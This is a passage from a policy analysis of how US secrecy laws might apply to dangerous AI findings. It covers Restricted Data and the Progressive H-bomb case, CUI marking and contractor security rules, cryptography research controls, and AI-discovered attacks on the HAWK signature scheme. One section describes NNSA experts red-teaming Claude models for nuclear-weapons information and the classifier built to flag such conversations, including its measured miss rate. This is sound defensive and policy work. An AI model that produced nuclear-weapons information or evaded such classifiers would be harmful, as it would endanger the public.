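That changed in 1979, when the political magazine *The Progressive* refused. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine planned to publish his explanation as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It – Why We're Telling It". Morland had no clearance and had relied on public information. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government replied that the article was dangerous because it presented together concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together.

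The government wanted a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional, because they have protected the press mainly to prevent censorship in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. This time Judge Robert Warren, of the federal district court in Wisconsin, granted a preliminary injunction against the magazine. He reasoned that the First Amendment's protection of speech could not require a court to risk a nuclear war that would end all speech.

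Warren also had to consider the magazine's state of mind, because the Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. Zhang and Henderson observe that once Warren accepted that the article could be harmful, he seems to have assumed the magazine had reason to believe this.

In September 1979, while the injunction was still in force, a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing essentially the same information. The government then dropped its lawsuit, the court lifted the injunction, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article. No higher court ruled on whether Warren had been right, and his decision does not bind other courts. The case remains the only one in which the government has sued a private party for refusing to keep Restricted Data secret.

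The injunction therefore delayed publication by about six months but did not prevent it. The lawsuit also publicized the article and allowed foreign governments to infer that Morland had found something real.

### Secrecy and scarce materials

It is hard to establish whether the scheme has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, note that nine states have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicised reports of any other group having them. They suggest that secrecy may have contributed indirectly to this limited spread. But the scarcity of plutonium and highly enriched uranium could have limited it just as much even without secrecy.

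General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, told the Senate in November 1945 that obtaining the uranium or plutonium had been harder than building the bomb. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper from public sources. Phillips wanted to show that almost any intelligent person could work out a design, and that governments therefore needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. The government classified his work. Nobody built the device, so we don't know whether it would have exploded, but the case suggests that secrecy about the basic principles could achieve little by then.

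American policy came to accept this in part. The 1946 Act assumed that helping a country build reactors also helped it build weapons. The 1954 Act nevertheless encouraged such help and relied on safeguards to keep nuclear material out of bombs. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, defended the policy by arguing that other countries had their own uranium and scientists.

Quist provides the best evidence that secrecy did slow other countries down. Between 1955 and 1978 officials declassified a large amount of nuclear information, and some of it helped other countries towards weapons more than expected. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 increased concern about this, and in 1981 Congress let the Energy Department restrict some of the declassified information again. If releasing the information helped those countries, keeping it secret must have been holding them back to some degree.

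The two kinds of evidence are compatible if secrecy matters most for methods of making scarce material. A weapon design is useless to someone without plutonium, but a cheap new way to enrich uranium would remove the main obstacle. This is probably why the government applied secrecy to private work on centrifuges in the 1960s and on lasers in 2001.

For AI, the scarce material is computing power. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science, but the comparison doesn't fit a model's weights. A thief who copies a bomb design still has to build the bomb, whereas one who copies the weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than it takes to train one. So keeping weights secret is likely to achieve more than keeping bomb designs secret did.

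### When a model's answer may be a nuclear secret

An AI model might produce Restricted Data without being trained on any. Zhang and Henderson argue that the case of a model that combines public facts into instructions for a nuclear weapon is much like Morland's, and that there is a high chance the law would treat its developer as having communicated Restricted Data. If the developer runs the model on its own computers and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers are secret. If the developer plans to release the weights, the weights might be Restricted Data from the moment training encoded the information in them, since filters are very hard to enforce once anyone can download a model. *The Progressive* is the nearest precedent for either conclusion, but it is not binding.

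Zhang and Henderson also suggest that a company's public warnings about nuclear risk could help show that it had reason to believe its model's answers were dangerous. This is awkward because a company that tests its models carefully and publishes honest warnings would create more evidence against itself than a careless competitor would.

Secrecy hinders private testing more immediately. Suppose a company's testers ask a model to design a nuclear weapon, and it gives a detailed answer. Testers without clearances may be unable to tell whether the answer is right, because the information they would check it against is secret. If it is right, they have produced Restricted Data, and the law limits their sharing it with colleagues or the public. OpenAI had the first problem with o1, a model it released in 2024. The company used no classified information or Restricted Data in its nuclear tests,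 and said this limited its ability to assess certain steps in developing a weapon. It believed that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone build one, but said a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department's involvement.

Anthropic went to the department, and since April 2024 experts from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, have tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of the company's Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that they began with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

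### The nuclear-risk classifier

After a year of these tests, the two sides built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and benign ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Each had something it could not show the other. The NNSA had to protect its secrets, and the company had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they worked around this:

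1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated artificial conversations, some harmful and some harmless, using example prompts from the NNSA, and ran the classifier on them.
4. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the system and repeated the cycle.

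Anthropic tested its classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

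The absence of false alarms in this test is only weak evidence that the classifier rarely makes them. If every error was a missed harmful prompt, the percentages imply that nearly three quarters of the test was harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless prompts out of 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones in real use, so a false alarm rate too low for this test to detect could still produce many false alarms.

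The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a share of real conversations. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these discussions. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who were sending them deliberately and did not know it was running. This is encouraging, though the testers were not trying to evade the classifier.

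Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls the whole exercise "security theater". *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon* gives Khlaaf's argument that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This underrates what a model can do with public information. Morland and Phillips had no access to secrets either, and the government still classified what they produced. Khlaaf's scepticism about the practical risk is better founded, because someone with a good design would still lack plutonium.

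The arrangement depends on good relations between the company and the government. Only the government can check a model's answers against the real secrets, so a company that loses this partner cannot replace it. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration gave that order on 27 February 2026. The dispute was about Anthropic's limits on military use of its models and had nothing to do with the classifier, but the Energy Department still began reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the company's technology, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

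The government has made it easier to use AI on secret nuclear weapons information. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system, built with Amazon Web Services, that can process information up to Secret/Restricted Data. It is the first system authorised to do so across the whole agency, and will host the agency's first work for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI for scientific research.

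### Could Congress make AI research secret?

Mark and Scher examined controlling dangerous AI by requiring government approval before a company releases a model, or by classifying AI research. They did not specifically endorse either as a priority. They treated the Atomic Energy Act as the natural precedent for classifying research because it covers work done outside government, including in universities.

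The president could not create such a scheme alone. Mark and Scher found no existing law that would authorise it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, but that law exists to secure supplies for national defence and contains little about restricting research. Recent Supreme Court decisions make it risky to rely on a broad reading of an old law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024) it ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

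Even with a new law, an agency might be too slow. Before a significant rule takes effect, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review the draft, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can then take another 90 days to review the final version. An agency needs separate approval to collect the same information from ten or more companies or people, and the steps Mark and Scher list for that approval total 268 days. They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from these procedures. But public comment and outside review also expose mistakes, and an agency with the power to make research secret would already work largely out of public view.

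The First Amendment is a harder obstacle. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic AI research fully, and commercial research perhaps somewhat less. Marking a paper as classified does not by itself stop anyone from publishing it, as the Pentagon Papers showed. The government would need a prior restraint, and Mark and Scher conclude that to get one it would have to prove that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". That wording comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion in the Pentagon Papers case. In its own brief opinion, the Court said only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justification.

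In 1979 the government could point to the known destructive power of nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI in September 2025 and thought courts would uphold a restraint only on hard evidence. Anthropic's tests in 2026 have since provided such evidence for one kind of information. A working attack on an unpatched browser could do immediate damage, and an expert could show a judge that it works. A paper on a better training method would do harm only after someone spent months and a great deal of money building a model with it and then misused the model. Stewart's test could therefore allow a court to suppress the attack for a few weeks, but it would probably protect most of the general research that a classification law would aim to cover.

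Mark and Scher think controls on releasing models would fare better in court. They doubt that the First Amendment protects weights, because weights instruct a machine and do not carry ideas between people, an argument that draws on *Bernstein*, a case about publishing encryption software. If a court disagreed, a licensing system could still survive with clear standards, prompt decisions, a right of appeal to the courts and the burden of proof on the government. They also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching law to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States.

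A classification law would also have to define which AI research is dangerous, and Congress failed at a similar task in 1946. A law covering nearly everything was workable then because nearly all American atomic research took place in government facilities. AI research is mostly private, and its dangerous results are hard to separate from its useful ones. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general improvements. A law broad enough to cover the research behind that skill would also cover much of the work on improving general models.

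Enforcement would also be harder than for nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher acknowledge that AI development needs less specialised equipment than a bomb, and that people can share research from a personal computer. They cite Jack Teixeira, an American airman who posted top secret documents on the chat service Discord. Prosecutors often avoid leak trials because the evidence may reveal more secrets. Mark and Scher argue, however, that monitoring would be even harder, perhaps impossible, without a classification scheme. This is a fair point about leaks from American laboratories, but an American law would do little about a foreign laboratory that made the same discovery and published it. A single publication can defeat secrecy, as it did in 1979, when a letter in a local newspaper made an injunction pointless.

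Secrecy can also slow the people it is meant to help. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that restricting what scientists could share with each other had delayed the American bomb, because nobody had put together the facts that showed enough uranium-235 could be produced for a bomb. British scientists, who could talk to each other more freely, worked this out in 1941. Szilard was not a neutral witness, since he disliked the Army's rules, but Quist also thinks the secretiveness of two leading scientists probably caused significant delay.

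A born-secret law that covered test results would close the gap that lets a company publish whatever it finds with its own model, but it could also block ordinary warnings. If such a law had applied to AI-discovered software flaws in April 2026, the flaw that Anthropic's engineers found in OpenBSD would have been a state secret as soon as they found it, and they would have needed official permission to report it.

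## Controlled Unclassified Information, the marking below secret

Much of what the US government keeps from the public is not classified. Tax returns, witness statements, companies' trade secrets and the security plans of dams need protection, although most leaks of them would not damage national security. Since 2010 the government-wide marking for such material has been Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). Pistillo and Stix suggested a "controlled" marking for some reports on precursory capabilities, and CUI is the obvious American candidate. People can read CUI without a security clearance, so an agency could show an official report on a software flaw to the volunteer who maintains the program.

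### The labels it replaced

Before 2010, agencies made up their own labels, such as "For Official Use Only", "Law Enforcement Sensitive" and "Sensitive But Unclassified". Two agencies could use the same label but handle the documents differently. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 56 such labels at 26 agencies. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) blames this practice for inconsistent protection, needlessly strict limits on who could see documents, and obstacles to permitted sharing. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made such obstacles a security problem, and officials conceived the CUI programme in the years that followed.

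President Obama signed Executive Order 13556 on 4 November 2010. The order kept the existing secrecy laws and required agencies to use one system for the material those laws cover. As with classification, officials must leave information unmarked if they have significant doubt about whether it qualifies. The detailed regulation, 32 CFR part 2002, followed in 2016.

### How the system works

Information must pass two tests to count as CUI. The government, or someone acting on its behalf, must create or possess it, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or permit agencies to control it. These tests come from the regulation's definition, which the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) reproduces in its guidance to contractors. Neither test concerns danger, so an official cannot mark a document as CUI just because they think it would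 be dangerous in the wrong hands.

ISOO keeps a public registry of CUI categories and the legal authority for each. A guide by PolicyRisk explains that agencies may use only these categories. CUI Basic gets a standard set of protections. CUI Specified, which includes grand jury information and some export-controlled technical data, is subject to particular rules set by the underlying law. Specified information is not necessarily more dangerous than Basic. The system therefore doesn't rank information by potential harm, as the levels from Confidential to Top Secret do, and it has no obvious way to give one AI capability more protection than another.

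A banner at the top of each page carries the marking. For example, "CUI//SP-CTI//NOFORN" means the document contains Specified information about military or space technology and may not be shared with foreigners. Other dissemination limits restrict a document to federal employees, to employees and contractors, or to named countries. Without such a limit, anyone with a "lawful government purpose" may have access, which can include a state official or a foreign partner. This standard is looser than the need-to-know requirement for classified information. The DoD Office of Inspector General describes the Pentagon's CUI programme as promoting sharing as far as possible, balanced with the necessary safeguards.

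Guidance that ISOO (2026) issued on 2 September requires agencies to give all CUI a specific date or event on which control will end. Agencies must also let people challenge a marking, and must tell every authorised holder the outcome.

Government computers that hold CUI must meet at least the "moderate" standard for confidentiality. ISOO says this level is for data whose exposure could have significant but not catastrophic consequences. The standard is adequate for most test scores, but by that definition it is too weak for a finding that could help someone cause a catastrophe, unless the agency adds further protection.

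### Two older markings with narrow subjects

Congress had already created two markings for unclassified but sensitive nuclear information. Both are now in the CUI registry, but their own statutes define what they cover far more precisely than a general label could.

Safeguards Information dates from 1980. It covers the detailed security arrangements of nuclear plants and materials, such as guard procedures and the location of equipment vital to a plant's safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, enforces the rules. They apply to anyone who produces or acquires the information, so a power company must protect even a security plan that its own staff wrote on its own computers. Readers must generally have a background check and a need to know.

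Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information came a year later, in the 1981 law that let the Energy Department restrict some declassified nuclear information again. It covers the design of certain nuclear facilities, their security measures, and some declassified weapon design information. Officials may control such information only if its release could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by significantly increasing the likelihood of illegal bomb-making, theft or sabotage. They must also apply the minimum restrictions necessary. The law originally allowed fines of up to $100,000 for each violation.

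Like the Atomic Energy Act's rules on weapons data, these statutes define the information they protect by subject, but the subjects are narrow. A reactor operator can usually tell whether a page describes the guards' patrol routes. Telling which pages of an AI company's research describe a dangerous capability is much harder, though a working attack on an unpatched program is about as easy to recognise as a patrol route.

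### Slow adoption and inconsistent marking

Fourteen years after the executive order, about half of federal agencies had completed a CUI policy, and fewer had brought their computer systems up to the required standard. ISOO collected these figures from 15 cabinet departments and 67 other agencies at the end of fiscal year 2024:

| Requirement | Original deadline | Complete | Under way | Non-compliant |
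|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency policy | End of 2020 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Physical security | End of 2021 | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| Computer systems | End of 2021 | 41% | 54% | 5% |

The agencies reported their own progress, so the true position may be worse. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not expect to have a policy until the end of 2029. The Interior Department gave 2031 as its date for physical security. Even the National Archives, which runs the programme for the whole government, had not finished its policy.

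ISOO attributes some of the delay to the pandemic and some to the White House's 2022 attempt to rewrite the rules, which led many agencies to slow down and wait. Its September 2026 guidance withdrew the missed deadlines. Under the guidance, every agency must already have a programme, but there are no new deadlines for those without one. ISOO also announced a companion notice that revised the conditions for waiving the rules.

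Agencies that have adopted the system do not always apply it well. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, reported on an inspector general's audit that found the Pentagon's CUI procedures haphazard and ineffective. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the audit because it feared that officials were using the marking to avoid scrutiny. The auditors attributed the problems to disorganisation rather than bad faith. They also found that the Pentagon and the National Archives disagreed about whether people in the legislative branch counted as federal government officials. This disagreement would matter for AI because Congress would need capability reports to write laws.

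Contractors make a similar complaint. Jon Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reported that companies and defence leaders called the government's marking practices a main operational challenge for the supply chain. They asked the Pentagon to enforce disciplined marking, including the marking of individual portions, and give clear guidance on common types of data. A company that does not know which files are CUI must either guess or protect all of them at great expense.

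### Security requirements for contractors

Defence contractors that hold CUI must follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Revision 2, the version in force for them, has 110 requirements. These include limiting who can use the firm's systems, requiring more than a password for many logins, keeping records of activity and encrypting CUI sent over open networks.

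For years the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they complied. In early 2018, weeks after the deadline for meeting the standard, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a US Navy contractor, including plans for a new submarine-launched anti-ship missile. The Washington Post reported the theft that June and said the data had been on an unclassified network, although officials thought the combined material could count as classified. The case shows that a state can do serious damage by stealing only data that is handled as unclassified.

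The Pentagon established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to check contractors' cybersecurity rather than take it on trust. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) put the required certification levels into defence contracts. Under Phase 1, which began on 10 November 2025, a firm that handles CUI must assess itself every three years and confirm each year that it still complies. Phase 2 would have required outside assessors for many contracts from 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July.

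Officials blamed the cost. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the requirements were driving small businesses away from defence work, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gave an estimate of over $7 billion for small businesses' compliance costs. The Pentagon expected a first outside assessment to cost a single small company about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. The $102,000 excludes the security work itself, because contractors should have completed it by the end of 2017.

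The distinction weakens the case for the suspension. *CMMC Pause*, by Hive Systems, which sells security services, describes internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses to a request for comments. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over what they had to protect. Some also objected to the price of outside assessments, but much of the cost came from requirements that the suspension left in place. If firms still find those requirements expensive, many have probably not been meeting them.

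Other evidence supports that suspicion. The Pentagon scores compliance out of 110 and deducts one, three or five points for most missing requirements, so a score can fall as low as −203. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, August 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. MORSE Corp paid $4.6 million and Georgia Tech Research Corporation $875,000 to settle cases over false certifications, according to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*. The Justice Department said MORSE had reported a score of 104 and a consultant later calculated −142.

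The rules were still changing in late 2026. In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, including better marking and possibly a narrower restart of Phase 2. Hive Systems noted that the Pentagon had approved none of them and set no new deadline. A separate proposal would extend CUI requirements to contractors across the government. National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026) describes the June version, which would have agencies list the CUI in each contract on a standard form. Contractors would have to protect the listed information, follow the newer Revision 3 of the NIST standard and report incidents within 72 hours, up from eight in the January 2025 draft.

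### The notice on AI

ISOO's notice of 30 March 2026 bars agency staff from entering CUI or classified information into any AI system that is internet-enabled, or that is connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control or to environments that fall short of the relevant security standards. Read literally, this rules out nearly every commercial model, even one that a cloud company runs in a facility approved for government data. But the notice also advises agencies to have their technology, security and CUI officials assess each system before deciding what information to allow on it. That advice would be largely pointless if the ban settled every case, so ISOO probably meant to leave room for approved systems run by outside companies.

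The notice also distinguishes "open" AI systems, which adapt to new inputs, from "closed" ones, which change only when someone modifies them. An "asymmetric" system takes in outside information but does not pass on what the user enters. ISOO defined these terms to help officials discuss the risks and did not attach a separate rule to any of them. The ban covers agency personnel, while a contractor's duties depend on its contract.

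ISOO has also begun to treat the two kinds of information more alike. It now issues guidance on both in a single series because agencies must consider both as "having national security implications" (ISOO, 2026).

### If a company sends a report to an agency

Suppose an American AI company finds that its unreleased model can break into the control software of water plants. The company voluntarily reports this, without a contract, to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The report contains the model's success rate, the prompts and tools the testers used, and a working attack on an unpatched flaw.

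Once CAISI receives the report, the government possesses it, which satisfies the first test for CUI. The second test requires a category, and no existing one is for dangerous AI capabilities as such. Three could cover at least part of the report:

- Proprietary business information includes product research and performance data that a company keeps confidential, and could cover the whole report. But it protects the company's commercial interests, so the justification for controlling the success rate would disappear if the company published it.
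- Protected Critical Infrastructure Information covers threats to systems such as water supplies. The company would have to submit the report through the Homeland Security Department's programme and ask for this protection. In return, the law shields the submission from public records requests and limits its use in civil lawsuits.
- Information about vulnerabilities in computer systems has its own category, which draws mainly on laws about federal systems. It would fit best if government agencies used the flawed software themselves.

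If the model instead helped a novice grow a dangerous virus, the proprietary category would probably be the only good fit. The agency would then be protecting the finding as a trade secret, although the real concern was public safety.

CAISI would have to mark its copy, keep it on a suitable computer system and limit access to people with a lawful government purpose. It could set the controls on the attack details to end when a patch is released, and those on the testing method to end on a different date. Its staff could not paste the report into a public chatbot, even one made by the same company. With a suitable agreement, CAISI could send the details to a water company engineer who has no security clearance, which would be much harder if the report were Secret.

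CAISI would need a legal exemption, such as the one for confidential commercial information, to refuse a freedom-of-information request for the report, because the marking alone is not enough. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption can apply when the owner customarily keeps the information private and the government has promised to keep it private.

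The company's own copy would not be affected, because the CUI regulation excludes information that a company keeps on its own systems and that did not come from the government or from work for it. ISOO's September guidance likewise binds the public only through law, regulation or a contract. The company could therefore publish its report the next day without breaking the CUI rules, although other laws might apply. If CAISI sent back a confidential analysis under an agreement, the company would have to protect it. If the company had done the tests under a government contract, the results on its own computers could be CUI from the start.

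A new category for dangerous AI capabilities would need legal authority, but not necessarily a new statute. A government-wide policy can authorize a CUI category, so the president could direct agencies to control such reports and ISOO could add the category to its registry. Every agency would then follow the same rules for its own copies. The new category could also define different protections for different kinds of capability information, which the existing categories do not.

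Only Congress could go much further. A statute modelled on Safeguards Information could require companies to protect their own findings, though AI developers, unlike reactor operators, have no federal licence to which such a duty could be attached. A statute could also create a freedom-of-information exemption, which the president cannot do by policy alone. CAISI would need one most for the results of its own tests, because the exemption for confidential commercial information covers what the government obtains from others but generally not what its own staff discover.

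## Cryptography research, from voluntary review to the 2026 encryption findings

Neither a CUI marking nor ordinary classification lets the US government control what private researchers discover on their own. In cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, officials have struggled to close this gap since the 1970s, trying export law, patent law, conditions on research grants and a voluntary review of papers. When AI models began finding weaknesses in encryption in 2026, officials again relied mainly on asking people to hold back.

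### Export law, patents and grants

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, long had almost no competition from American universities. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method by which two people who have never met can agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Their method began public-key cryptography, on which most secure internet connections now rely. According to an internal NSA history declassified in 2009, the agency had regarded the technique as classified but accepted that the two men had found it without access to secrets.

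In 1977 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, was planning a symposium that included several papers on cryptography. Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, sent a letter warning that presenting them might expose the authors and the IEEE to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act, which treated militarily useful cryptography as a munition requiring an export licence. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The symposium went ahead, with faculty advisers presenting some graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing, and the government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

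Patent law gave the government stronger powers. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can inspect patent applications, and the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if disclosure would harm national security. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. He could have been fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years for telling anyone except federal agents how it worked. The patent office did not explain its decision or say how long the order would last. Three engineers in Seattle also received an order, for a cheap voice scrambler they had planned to sell. After widespread protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order in October.

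Unlike the executive order on classification, the Invention Secrecy Act applies to private inventions with no connection to the government. But the patent office can use it only on people who apply for a patent. Someone who finds a way to break a code seldom has a reason to apply, and an AI company that made such a discovery with its own model could avoid the Act by not filing.

The NSA also took an interest in research grants. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, let the agency comment on cryptography proposals but would not accept unexplained objections. In 1980 Inman warned the NSF that publishing the work proposed by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest could seriously harm national security. Adleman and Rivest were two of the three inventors of RSA, a widely used public-key system. The NSF funded Adleman anyway, on condition that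 he report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected to the same condition. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest received a grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF agreed on different wording.

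### The voluntary review of papers

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, created the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered requiring authors to submit all cryptography papers to the NSA but rejected the idea, partly because it could not tell how much secrecy was necessary. It had not sought security clearances for its members, which limited what the NSA could show them.

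The group recommended that authors voluntarily send their manuscripts to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. The agency would promptly return each paper and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors could ignore the outcome. Davida was the group's only dissenter. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge about real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one.

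By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found national security implications in two. Wallerstein reports that the parties resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction but does not say whether the authors changed anything. The low number of flagged papers suggests that the NSA did not abuse the scheme. It is weaker evidence that the scheme would have stopped a dangerous paper, because an author who expected an objection could choose not to submit. The NSA itself feared that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would slip through, and it expected the danger to grow as more people entered the field.

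Wallerstein thought the arrangement suited cryptography because the field was unusual. Only a few dozen researchers worked in it, mostly with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA had the expertise to judge those papers, and few of them caused problems. The review had no legal force and later fell out of use, most likely because the field outgrew it. Once cryptography became an international discipline and a large industry, one American agency could not expect to review every paper before publication, and researchers abroad had little reason to submit theirs.

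### Directive 189: classify or leave alone

President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 on 21 September 1985, making it American policy to keep the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, in contrast to proprietary research and industrial development. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, officials must classify it. They may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified work unless a statute allows it.

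This policy fits poorly with a "controlled" marking for dangerous AI capabilities. If a university team tested AI models under a federal grant and planned to publish its results, an official who considered the results dangerous would have to classify them or leave them unrestricted, unless a statute allowed something in between. But the directive does not cover AI companies' privately funded work, which produces many of the most worrying findings, and any president can replace the directive.

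### Bernstein and source code as speech

The government could still use export law. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption system called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. Bernstein sued, arguing that the licence requirement kept him from freely teaching his algorithm, presenting it at conferences or posting it online.

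In 1996 a federal district court ruled in *Bernstein* that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. A three-judge appeals panel agreed 2–1 in 1999, but did not extend the ruling to object code, the version a machine runs. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules in 2000, before any rehearing. Mark and Scher therefore stress that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and they read it narrowly, as applying to software used directly in academic research.

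The reasoning would still help anyone who wanted to publish a paper on breaking encryption, or readable source code that carried out the attack.

### HAWK, an attack on a scheme not yet in use

A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the main families of public-key systems now in use. NIST, the US standards institute, has therefore adopted "post-quantum" replacements and is evaluating more. One candidate was HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

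On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack while working with one researcher, in about 60 hours and at a cost of roughly $100,000. Halving a key's strength reduces the number of steps needed to find it to about the square root of the original number, so a search that once took 2<sup>128</sup> steps would take about 2<sup>64</sup>. The model also sped up an existing attack on a seven-round version of AES-128, a widely used cipher, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The full cipher has ten rounds, and neither attack affected systems in use.

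HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Publishing the attack harmed no users, because nobody yet depended on the scheme, and it kept a weak design from becoming a standard. Publication also let other experts check the claim. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that an attack like this is extremely easy to verify. Anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. The faster attack on AES is harder to check. Even a computer-checked proof may need a human expert to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

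Willison (2026) quoted Green's view that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world is already replacing its public-key systems, so public attacks can expose weak candidate replacements before people rely on them.

### The weaknesses announced in December

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

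Government officials had known for months that something like this was coming. According to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), private talks began in the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. It is not public whether the companies reported the specific weaknesses then or later in the year.

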